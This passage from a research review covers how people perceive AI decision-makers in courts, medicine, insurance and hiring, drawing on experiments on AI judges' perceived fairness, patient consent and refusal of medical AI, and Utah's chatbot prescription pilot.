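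Control mattered more in the third experiment, where the algorithm or expert picked a romantic date and the benefit was a more accurate match (95% instead of 75%). Control explained about 28% of the variation and accuracy about 18%. Participants also had a small but significant preference for the human (d = −0.23). If people guard their control more closely in personal matters, the investment results are weak evidence about custody or medical treatment.

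Schaap and colleagues suggest that researchers should stop using "algorithmic aversion" as the name of a general phenomenon. Their results show that whether people reject an algorithm depends on what it offers, but they are weaker evidence that people have no preference at all. In the first experiment, participants leaned slightly towards the human (d = −0.11). This is close to Li and colleagues' average, and 211 participants are too few to detect such a small effect reliably.

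People can also disagree strongly when the average is near zero. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not. Those others matter a great deal for consent, because nobody else can consent on their behalf.

### Taking advice and being judged

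Participants in the forecasting and investment experiments were in much the same position as an employer choosing hiring software. They wanted the most accurate forecast because they profited from it. A job applicant wants to be hired, so greater accuracy helps her if she is well qualified, but an unqualified applicant might do better with a careless recruiter.

She also has less control, since she can't ignore the software's conclusion or move her score by two percentiles. She usually sees only her own case, so she can't watch the software make mistakes as the forecasting participants did. A rejection may also affect her sense of her own standing, unlike a wrong forecast about a stranger's exam results.

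Qin and colleagues' pool mixes these positions, since it includes studies of both job applicants and people taking advice. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who thinks ranking CVs is impersonal work that AI does better, and an applicant who regards her application as very personal. The same software would belong in different rows of the table depending on whose view the researchers used, and a single rating by outside coders can't capture that disagreement.

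Some evidence suggests that personal involvement makes people less receptive to AI. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that compared people who only evaluated advice with people who had to decide whether to follow it. Those who had to decide preferred human advice, though less so when the matter had little personal relevance, while those who only evaluated it showed no significant preference. Surveys of onlookers may therefore underestimate resistance among people whose own cases are being decided. But even the participants who had to decide could reject the advice, which people subject to an AI decision usually can't do.

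### Do the findings apply to AI in 2026?

Attitudes may have changed since these studies, because the newest articles in Qin and colleagues' pool date from 2022 and AI systems in 2026 are far more capable than the formulas in the early experiments. Li and colleagues found that acceptance rose by about 0.02 standard deviations with each later year of publication. At that rate, the average preference for humans would disappear in seven or eight years, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true trend could be close to zero.

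Qin and colleagues' two conditions imply that as people come to see AI as more capable, they should start to prefer it for impersonal tasks, such as checking whether a form is complete. They should remain reluctant to use it for tasks where they want personal treatment, since their preference for humans on those tasks was no smaller when they thought AI was more capable.

A chatbot that discusses someone's circumstances at length might change their mind about whether AI can treat people as individuals. The evidence on making AI more human-like is mixed. Castelo and colleagues found that after people read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions, they relied on an algorithm about as much for a subjective task as for an objective one. Li and colleagues found lower acceptance of AI that looked human or used human-like language, but only 18 of their effect sizes involved such systems.

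There is even less evidence about real decisions. Only seven of Li and colleagues' 287 effect sizes came from real-world settings. Acceptance was higher when participants could earn more by performing well. This gives them a reason to favour an accurate algorithm, and a defendant or benefits claimant may not share that reason. Organisations are also starting to let AI make decisions as well as advise on them, as Utah's prescription programme plans to do. Since people are less accepting of AI that acts than of AI that advises, resistance could grow even as the systems improve.

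## Do people think an AI judge can be fair?

On average, people rate an AI judge as slightly less fair than a human one. They value some of the same things in an AI-run court as in an ordinary one, including a hearing. Some legal theorists think a hearing is pointless before a machine that cannot respond to reasons, but psychologists have long known that people apply social rules to computers. For example, people rate a computer more kindly when that same computer asks for the rating. Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on how ordinary Americans view the fairness of AI judges.

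### The robot court experiments

In September 2020, 1,710 people each read one of three stories about a 25-year-old named John Smith. In the first, the terms of purchase force him into arbitration over a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudge on the lens, and he is refused a refund. In the second, the police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he is refused bail. In the third, he has robbed a bank with a gun, and the frightened teller has died of a heart attack. He asks for a lighter sentence for manslaughter but gets the maximum.

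The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, and described both as highly competent. They also varied whether John had a hearing. In the AI version, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Finally, they varied whether the decision was interpretable. Interpretable decisions followed a flowchart that John could retrace to see how much each factor had counted. The other decisions, whether by a human or the algorithm, used rigorous reasoning that was too complex to describe simply.

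Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the procedure was fair. An AI decision-maker lowered the average rating by 0.466 points, while a hearing raised it by 0.297 and an interpretable decision by 0.305.

The type of case mattered more than who decided it. Fairness ratings averaged 4.97 when a human judge gave John the maximum prison term for bank robbery and 4.42 when an AI did, but only 3.59 when a human arbitrator refused him a refund for a camera. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Participants may also have felt that the bank robber deserved his sentence.

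The human-AI fairness gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing. The differences between these gaps could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that people mind an AI judge more when the decision is a moral one. But the experiment was too small to rule out a much larger gap in sentencing.

The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. An AI judge lowered ratings by 0.578 points, while a hearing raised them by 0.287 and an interpretable decision by 0.295. The AI's effect was about a third of a standard deviation, so many people who read about the AI judge rated it higher than others rated the human judge.

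### Can a hearing make up for an AI judge?

Chen and colleagues propose "algorithmic offsetting", which means adding enough procedural fairness to an AI-run process to cancel the penalty for using AI. In the second experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.287 points and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.295, for a total of 0.582, while using an AI judge lowered them by 0.578. Ratings of an AI judge with both features did not differ significantly from ratings of a human judge with neither.

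That comparison favors the AI because it sets the best AI procedure against the worst human one. The table gives average ratings from the second experiment. The hearing rows average over both kinds of decision, and the interpretability rows average over cases with and without a hearing. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Procedure | Human judge | AI judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
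| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Decision hard to interpret | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Decision easy to interpret | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

One feature alone is not enough to close the gap. People rate an AI judge with a hearing (4.30) as less fair than a human judge without one (4.59). If the human judge offers the same features as the AI, the gap doesn't shrink. Adding features to an AI judge could offset the gap where overloaded officials decide cases on paper and nobody gets a hearing, especially as AI hearings may be cheaper to provide. In a court that already gives everyone a hearing, replacing the judge with an AI would make the process seem less fair.

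A hearing may also matter less to people before an AI judge than before a human one, though they evidently still give it some weight. In the first experiment, a hearing added 0.47 points for human judges and 0.13 for AI judges. In the second, it added 0.36 and 0.23. Neither difference was statistically significant, so Chen and colleagues report no evidence that a hearing matters more before a human. But both differences are in the same direction, and weighting them by their precision gives a combined difference of about 0.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.35.

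The experiments probably understate the value of a hearing before a human or AI judge, because about a fifth of participants in the second experiment could not correctly recall whether John had received one.

### Why people rate the AI lower

After the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used a mediation analysis to look for beliefs that might explain the fairness gap. A belief mediates an effect if the treatment changes the outcome by changing the belief. If people rate the AI judge as less fair only because they think it makes more mistakes, then people who gave the two judges the same accuracy score should also find them equally fair.

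The analysis attributed 29.3% of the gap (0.174 of 0.594 points) to beliefs about accuracy and 27.3% to beliefs about thoroughness (whether the judge considered all the relevant facts). Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12.0%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a good chance to put his case accounted for only 2.0%. Chen and colleagues infer that the gap has more to do with decision quality than with anything distinctively human, and that it could close or even reverse as AI improves.

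This is weak evidence, partly because the researchers could not randomly assign people's beliefs about accuracy. Someone who dislikes computers might rate the AI lower on both fairness and accuracy without either opinion causing the other. Chen and colleagues adjust for people's trust in legal authorities, but they have to assume that no bias of this kind remains, and they acknowledge that they can't check this.

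The order of the questions adds to the problem. Participants rated fairness first and then thoroughness, understanding, accuracy and voice, so they may have chosen the later answers to fit the first one. Having a hearing clearly raised fairness ratings, but the experimenters gave John a hearing equally often under both kinds of judge, so voice could explain little of the difference between them. The 2.0% for voice therefore doesn't show that voice is unimportant.

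A stronger test would randomly vary what people are told about the judge's accuracy. If the gap does depend on accuracy, some recent findings might change people's minds. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy swayed the judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports the same result for other leading models.

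Whether that makes the AI a better judge depends on what people want from judges, and those who think courts should have room for mercy could take the same result as a reason to keep humans. Older, simpler tools also don't have an especially good record. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that humans sometimes match algorithms at predicting reoffending and sometimes do worse. It also describes one bail tool whose recommendations produced more false positives than the judges did.

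Qin and colleagues found that greater capability did not lead people to favor AI for tasks they thought called for personal treatment. If people see a bail hearing as such a task, proof of accuracy might close only part of the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges.

### When people face the penalty themselves

The readers of John's story had nothing to lose, but participants in *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) played for real money in groups of five. Four members received 200 points each and chose how many to pay into a common project. Each point paid in earned each of the four half a point. The group did best if everyone paid in everything, but each player did better by holding back. Anyone who held back faced a fine and chose whether a computer or the fifth player would impose it.

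The researchers varied how much discretion there was in setting fines. In one version, the computer and the human had to follow the same published table, so a player who put in 100 points was fined 95 either way. In another, the same player could be fined 95 or 150 points. The computer picked between the two at random, while the human could choose. In a third version, players did not know the size of the fine in advance.

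People who had broken the rule badly preferred the computer when the fine was uncertain. Having cheated the group, they might reasonably have expected an annoyed human to pick the larger fine, and preferred to leave the amount to chance. Their preference doesn't necessarily mean they thought the computer had a better right to punish them.

After being fined, players rated how fair the fine was. The ratings were similar for the human and the computer, except when the human could choose and picked the smaller fine. Players thought that fairer than the same fine from the computer. A plausible explanation is that they saw the human's choice as leniency and the computer's as luck. Chen and colleagues' stories could not have shown this difference, because John never gets a lenient decision in them.

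This experiment provides only limited evidence about AI judges. The two fines in the example were worth about €3.50 and €5.60, and only one of the 20 rounds counted for payment. Players rated the punisher they had picked, so the computer's ratings came only from players who had been willing to use it. The computer applied a table or a random draw, which is very different from weighing evidence about a camera lens.

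Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by robots* (2024) similarly found that people may choose an algorithm but judge human decisions more favourably. In an online experiment on redistribution, over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, and concern about human bias did not explain the preference. Yet participants rated human decisions more favourably, and their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and ideas of fairness. Someone who opts for an AI judge may therefore still resent its ruling, so a high take-up rate would be weak evidence that litigants think the AI is fair.

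People may also think an AI judge is effective without thinking it is fair. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, asked people about punishments for leaving dog waste on public roads and for lighting fires in dry areas. Participants thought the same punishment would deter more when it came from an AI, although only the dog waste result was statistically significant on its own.

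### Judges who use AI

Courts are much more likely to give a judge an AI assistant than to replace the judge. In *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, Zheng (2026) reported for the *South China Morning Post* that judges in Shenzhen, with the help of an AI system, each handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. Zheng also reported that dozens more Chinese cities will adopt the system.

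In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, a sequel to the robot court experiments, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate decisions about bail, prison sentences and arbitration claims. Either a human or an algorithm decided alone, or a human checked what an algorithm had recommended. Even minimal human review eliminated the fairness gap. This is fairly encouraging for courts, but the researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

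In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) also found that people rated a decision made jointly by a human and an AI about as fair as a human's, and a decision made by an AI alone as less fair. But the study had only 264 participants, or about 88 for each kind of judge if the groups were equal, so it would often miss a difference of a third of a standard deviation. It therefore can't show that people consider joint decisions just as fair as human ones.

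Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, found that people rated judges slightly lower for using AI. They gave 1,800 Americans a story about a judge who relied on expertise alone, consulted an AI tool as well, or relied on the tool entirely. On scales from 1 to 5, legitimacy averaged 3.32 for expertise alone, 3.24 for expertise with AI and 3.14 for AI alone. Procedural justice averaged 3.44, 3.35 and 3.21 in the same order. The drop from expertise alone to expertise with AI was only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

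Participants also picked words, such as "honesty" or "biased", that matched the story. The score, positive words minus negative ones, was 7.20 for the judge who used only expertise, 5.59 for the one who consulted AI and 1.41 for the one who relied on it. The difference was far larger than on the legitimacy scale, probably because most of that scale's questions were about judges in general, and one story about one judge shouldn't much change anyone's view of the profession.

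These results conflict less with the 2026 experiments than they seem to. Readers who learn that a judge "fully relies" on a tool know that the judge has given up deciding, while those who learn that the judge briefly reviewed a recommendation can assume that the judge would have caught a serious mistake. If that assumption is what reassures people, they are relying on something the wording doesn't establish.

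Views also differ by race. In the 2026 experiments, human review closed the gap between human and AI courts completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. An earlier summary of the work, NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, reports that the gap was smaller among Black participants to begin with. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a US study by Kim and Peng in which racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judging more than the majority did, although people overall preferred human judges. Adding a human judge will do less to reassure people who distrust human judges, and Fine and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 84% of Black adults thought that courts and law enforcement treat Black people less fairly than White people.

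Black participants in Fine and colleagues' study gave higher legitimacy ratings than the other groups, and the researchers suggest that they may be more open to AI. But these ratings were averaged over all three kinds of judge, and the drop in legitimacy with AI was not significantly smaller among Black participants than among others.

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) tested whether Japanese people defer more to a judge than to an AI. In Japan, members of the public sit with professional judges and help decide the sentence. In two experiments, each with over 1,700 participants, people read about a killing within a family. The judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence, or the other way round. Participants then gave their own view on an eight-point scale.

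It made no detectable difference which recommendation came from the judge and which from the AI. The circumstances did matter, and participants were far more lenient towards a woman who had killed a violent husband than towards one who had killed a sick husband because she was fed up with him. Watamura and colleagues conclude that people gave the judge and the AI similar weight, but the result would have been the same if participants had ignored both. The researchers also excluded about half of each sample for failing attention checks, which leaves some doubt about whom the remaining half represents.

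### What readers can tell us about litigants

Most of these studies ask onlookers, who are the right group for some purposes because a court's standing depends partly on millions of people who will never appear before it. If the public thinks AI courts are unfair, a government that wants to introduce them has a problem, whatever litigants think.

It is harder to know from these ratings how someone in John's position would feel. Observers in Thibaut and Walker's experiments overlooked features of a trial that mattered to the people in it, and readers judging John's case could do the same. A reader may see a hearing before an AI as a small improvement in the procedure, but the defendant has to plead for his freedom to a computer. Even for the question on voice, readers in the robot court experiments had to guess how John felt.

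The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Readers were assured only in general terms that the AI was accurate, while a defendant, like a job applicant, would also consider his own chances. The players who had broken the rule in Locci and Massoni's game seem to have done this.

In an experiment by Yalcin and colleagues, summarised by Watamura and colleagues, participants imagined they were going to court to divorce their partner. They trusted a human judge more than an algorithm and were more willing to file the case if a human would decide it. Imagining a case puts people closer to a litigant's position, but it is still very different from going through a divorce.

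Research on people with real legal problems is scarce. Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* describes a project in which Zhiyu Li and Benjamin Chen surveyed about 1,000 internet users and interviewed over 100 people seeking legal aid. They found that internet and AI technologies were helping courts with their backlogs and giving litigants cheaper ways to settle disputes. John's story leaves out cost and delay, since the human judge is free and available immediately. A tenant trying to recover a deposit might choose an AI's decision this week over a human's next year, even if they thought the AI was less fair.

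## Will patients accept a medical decision made by AI?

Most patients accept AI that helps their doctor, but far fewer accept AI that works without one. Unlike defendants and job applicants, patients usually want the same thing as whoever supplies the AI, which is a correct diagnosis. Accuracy should therefore win over more people in medicine than in courts or hiring.

### Uniqueness neglect

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports experiments that much of the later work builds on. In the first, students could sign up for a free stress assessment, and all of them read that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. About 40% signed up when the provider was a doctor and about 26% when it was a computer. In later experiments, people would pay less for automated care. They also gave less weight to differences in performance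 when one of the providers was automated, so patients may give an AI less credit for outperforming a doctor than they would give another doctor.

Longoni and colleagues attribute patients' resistance to medical AI to uniqueness neglect, the concern that AI will overlook what is unusual about a patient's body or circumstances. A patient with this concern may believe that software is right 85% of the time and still expect to be among the other 15%. As this explanation predicts, people who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more. Longoni and colleagues also found that uniqueness neglect had no effect when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the AI treated somebody else, or when it supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing the doctor.

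The second of these is the most telling, because a general dislike of computers should apply to other people's care too. The third is harder to interpret, because a doctor might notice what is unusual about a patient, but might also catch ordinary mistakes or be someone to hold responsible. The first is a little worrying for consent, since a company can call its software personalised without changing how it works.

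In 2020, critics reanalysed the data and pointed out that participants clearly preferred the AI when they knew it outperformed the human. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* that they had only claimed resistance when all else is equal. On this view, patients weigh their dislike of automation against other things, so someone might choose a doctor over an AI when both are right 90% of the time, but choose the AI if it is right 95% of the time and the doctor 85%. A good enough AI could then overcome resistance, at least among patients who know and believe the figures.

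### AI that assists and AI that acts alone

Patients in large surveys are fairly positive about AI as an assistant. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), 62.0% of 12,652 respondents had a positive attitude to health care facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis. Men were slightly more positive than women (63.9% against 59.9%). Attitudes varied much more with self-reported knowledge of AI. Among people who called themselves AI experts, 79.7% were positive, compared with 46.2% of those who said they knew nothing about it. People who already like AI may be more likely to learn about it, so these figures don't show that explaining AI to patients would make them more positive.

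Patients support medical AI less when no doctor is involved. *Exploring Primary Care Patients’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a review of interview studies, cites a representative Dutch survey in which 78% of women did not fully support AI reading mammograms without a radiologist. It also cites a study in which most patients would side with the doctor if the doctor and the AI disagreed about a diagnosis. In *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, most patients accepted AI in future eye screening, but most also wanted it only to double-check the ophthalmologist. They might feel differently in a clinic that has no ophthalmologist.

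Experiments give a less favorable picture of AI assistance. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults saw a portrayal of a doctor that either didn't mention AI or said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. They then rated the doctor on five-point scales.

| What the doctor uses AI for | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book an appointment |
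|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Mentioning AI lowered every rating, whichever of the three uses was described. Mentioning AI in treatment lowered willingness to book by about 0.4 standard deviations, assuming the four groups were of similar size. Differences between the three uses were not statistically significant. If patients mainly feared that a machine would misjudge their case, we would expect AI that handles appointments to lower ratings less, because it doesn't judge cases. Participants may have taken any mention of AI as a sign that the doctor was short of time or less interested in patients.

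Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reviews them and finds that some report equal trust in doctors with and without AI, while others report less trust in doctors who use it. Experiments and surveys may disagree partly because people have different comparisons in mind. A survey respondent who likes the idea of a hospital with AI may picture a modern hospital, whereas an experiment participant who reads that one doctor uses AI compares that doctor with others who are not described as using it.

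Patients also care about who benefits from the AI. Focus group participants in *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* were open to AI if doctors spent the time it saved on their patients, but gave staff cuts and a faster flow of patients as major reasons to reject it. A hospital could therefore win patients' support for an AI and then lose it because of how it uses the time saved, even if the AI works as promised.

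### Do patients have to be told?

*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, opened much of the debate on disclosure. It imagines a patient whose doctor recommends prostate surgery and explains its risks thoroughly, but doesn't mention that the recommendation came from an AI that had analysed the patient's records. Cohen concluded that American courts would generally be unlikely to hold the doctor liable for the omission. He thought the case for liability was stronger if the patient had asked about AI, or if the system was especially opaque, played an outsized part in the decision, or was meant to save money rather than improve the patient's health.

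People use "consent for medical AI" to mean different things. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* separates three questions: whether the patient consents to the treatment, whether the AI's role is material to that choice, and whether the patient's data is used lawfully. A patient can validly agree to an operation and to the hospital's handling of her records without knowing that software ranked the operation above the alternatives. Information is material, roughly, if a reasonable patient would think it important to the decision. By that test, clinicians wouldn't need to tell a patient that AI corrected the spelling in a letter, but they would need to tell her that it estimated her individual risk.

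Opponents of a general duty to disclose say that doctors have never asked permission for each tool they use. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, one bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for the type of suture. Physicians in the study worried that notices would overwhelm patients and add to paperwork, while patient advocates wanted notification, especially when AI was used for diagnosis or treatment plans. The suture comparison works well for AI that sharpens an image, but less well for Cohen's patient, who may be hearing a machine's judgement when he thinks it is his doctor's.

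Patients are divided. *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance* reports a survey on AI in diagnosing prostate cancer from tissue samples. Of 130 patients, 43.8% would be comfortable with a clinically approved AI without more information, 50.8% wanted access to more, and 4% would refuse it whatever they learned. They cared more about how the technology had been tested than about how it was developed, and 82% thought it important to know who was ultimately responsible for the diagnosis. Telling patients only that the hospital uses AI would leave out both how it was tested and who is responsible.

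According to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, doctors rarely tell patients when AI has contributed materially to a reported finding, though several American health systems have begun to mention AI in their consent forms for imaging. *Informed Consent in AI-Augmented Dentistry and Dental Research* distinguishes such formal notice from telling patients about an AI's limitations, possible bias and how well it has been validated. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* notes that Italy now requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care. However, such a law can produce many notices that go unread.

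If mentioning AI makes patients less willing to book an appointment, as the experiment on doctors who use AI suggests, then AI use is material to many patients' decisions, and some of their trust in doctors who don't disclose it depends on not knowing. Patients' reluctance also gives those doctors a reason not to tell them. Some patients may be avoiding good doctors out of prejudice against AI, and may be worse off as a result, but that is a reason to explain how well the AI has performed as well as to disclose its use.

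### A right to refuse

Telling patients about an AI is of limited use if they can't act on the information. A respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* asked what happens to patients who don't want AI: "If they say no, then what? No treatment?" The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020) that patients should be able to withdraw from both uses of AI. They give three reasons: doctors help patients form preferences and act on them, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and patients may have rational concerns about what AI will do to health care and society.

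The obvious objection is that patients who refuse a more accurate AI will suffer for it. A Swedish trial of breast screening offers a good test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported the full results of the trial, which randomised about 106,000 women. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and it raised no more false alarms. If eight in every thousand women screened have a cancer to find, AI support would detect one extra cancer for about every 1,900 women screened.

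Refusing AI could harm patients' health less than this suggests. Each percentage is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the "interval" cancers that doctors diagnose before the next screening. Suppose screening finds 50 cancers and 18 more appear later, which gives 50/68, or 74%. If a new method found the same 50 and another 20 that would never have caused illness, the figure would rise to 70/88, or 80%, without helping anybody. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, which suggests some of the gain was real, but that difference was not statistically significant.

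The trial also didn't test AI acting alone. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång et al., 2023), an earlier report on the trial, describes how the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. So the best evidence that refusing AI reduces accuracy comes from the arrangement that patients mind least, AI supporting a radiologist. It isn't evidence against the preference of the Dutch women who wanted a radiologist involved, because every woman in the trial had one.

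The women learned about the study in their screening invitations, and the researchers randomised those who did not opt out. This is weaker than asking each woman to agree, since a woman who never read the invitation would be included just like one who approved. The study does show that a large screening programme can let women opt out and still get its results. But the women accepted only a chance of having AI involved, so their participation doesn't measure how many would choose it.

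Even if refusing AI clearly made a patient's diagnosis less accurate, that alone wouldn't defeat the right to refuse it, because competent patients may already refuse treatment that would save their lives. The effect on other patients is a better argument against the right. Interim results from the trial showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. In the prostate survey, 4% of respondents refused AI outright. If the same share of women refused it and had two radiologists instead, the saving would still be about 42%. If half refused, it would be 22%. The right therefore adds little work when few people use it, at least while the hospital still employs enough radiologists to honour it.

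The trial also weakens some of Ploug and Holm's grounds more than others. Their first ground matters much more for choosing a treatment than for reading a mammogram, which involves little discussion of what a patient values. Their second can make uniqueness neglect a reasonable worry. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* warns that systems may perform worse for patients who are rare in the training data, including children, people with a high body mass index and people with darker skin. Such a patient has good reason to ask whether an average of 80.5% applies to her. Their third ground has nothing to do with accuracy, and the focus group participants who objected to replacing radiologists would presumably have objected even to a very accurate replacement.

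*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* takes the moderate position that doctors should respect a patient's refusal of AI when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, without giving her worse or needlessly delayed care. This is easy to apply to a mammogram in Sweden, but it doesn't protect the patients whose refusal would matter most, those whose only nearby clinic has replaced its specialist with software.

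### Prescriptions without a doctor

Utah's prescription programme goes further than screening because it is designed to let an AI act first and have doctors check afterwards. To renew a prescription through Doctronic's chatbot, a patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the label or bottle. The chatbot checks a pharmacy database, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in her health, and then either approves a renewal for up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the price as $4.

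The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, sets out the terms. Before the chatbot discusses the prescription, the company must identify itself and tell the patient that she is dealing with generative AI, exactly how it will use and share her data, and how to complain to the state. She must acknowledge this before continuing. The company's proposal adds that patients will consent to take part and can ask for a human doctor at any point. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes that consultation as free and available around the clock.

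This is better than most patients get when AI contributes to their care, and patients lose little by refusing. But the required disclosures don't include how often doctors disagree with the chatbot, or whether a doctor will check this particular renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, even in the later phases, when no doctor has to see the case first. Patients who read the label could easily conclude that the doctor made the decision. The name does at least identify somebody responsible, which the prostate patients most wanted to know, and the state forbids the companies from broadly disclaiming liability in their terms.

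*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest, bringing the share that at least one doctor thought appropriate to 97%. The 97% figure is generous because the second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, which could only raise the rate, and did not recheck the approved cases, which could have lowered it. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it overly cautious 31% of the time. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has begun an independent review.

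Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". That is decent evidence of acceptance among people who had already chosen a chatbot, but it excludes the patients who went elsewhere because they wanted a doctor. A doctor was also checking every user's result at that stage, so repeat use doesn't yet show that patients would accept the chatbot on its own.

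The state has since made it harder for the chatbot to start acting alone. Before it can, doctors must check 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, instead of 250 overall, and the office must approve the change. Officials refused the medical licensing board's request for a halt, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, but they set up a working group with the board. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and the office has to decide on any extension.

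Utah's newest programme lets an AI issue initial prescriptions, which, unlike renewals, don't repeat a decision that a doctor once made. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that examines photographs of an adult's face, along with clinical information, and prescribes creams for acne that isn't severe. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors will review a weekly sample. The system can only choose from treatments approved in advance, and the company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations. Acne cream is a sensible place to start, because a wrong choice does little harm and is easy to reverse. For the same reason, patients' willingness to use the app will be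 weak evidence of whether they would let an AI choose a cancer treatment.

### Decisions about who pays

American patients also face medical decisions by insurers, who choose whether to pay for their care. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the news organisation ProPublica, describes a system that flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests or procedures billed. Cigna's doctors then signed off the refusals in batches, rejecting over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna said the system was simple sorting software rather than AI, and that it didn't deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment.

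In a lawsuit filed in 2023, the families of two elderly patients alleged that another insurer, UnitedHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients should need nursing care, and stopped paying when that time was up, against the advice of the patients' doctors. According to the complaint, about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals could be far lower than 90%. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

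Nobody asks patients whether an insurer may use such software on their claims. They agreed to a policy, often one that an employer chose, and the insurer would say that deciding what it covers is its own business. Cohen's exceptions suggest why that answer may not satisfy patients. Software meant to control spending doesn't serve the patient's interest as a diagnostic tool does, and applying the insurer's rules more accurately may leave her worse off. A patient in Utah must acknowledge disclosures before a chatbot renews her blood pressure tablets for $4, and she can ask for a doctor instead. But if her insurer's software recommends ending her mother's nursing care, the family may not find out until the refusal arrives.

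## How do job applicants react to being judged by AI?

Most job applicants want a person to decide whether to hire them, but many will let an AI interview them. Their average reaction to an algorithm making the decision is only mildly negative. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants, covering decisions such as hiring and promotion. *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions* (Moritz, 2025) gives the average effect as a correlation of −0.13 (a d of about −0.26), where a negative value means people reacted worse to an algorithm than to a human.

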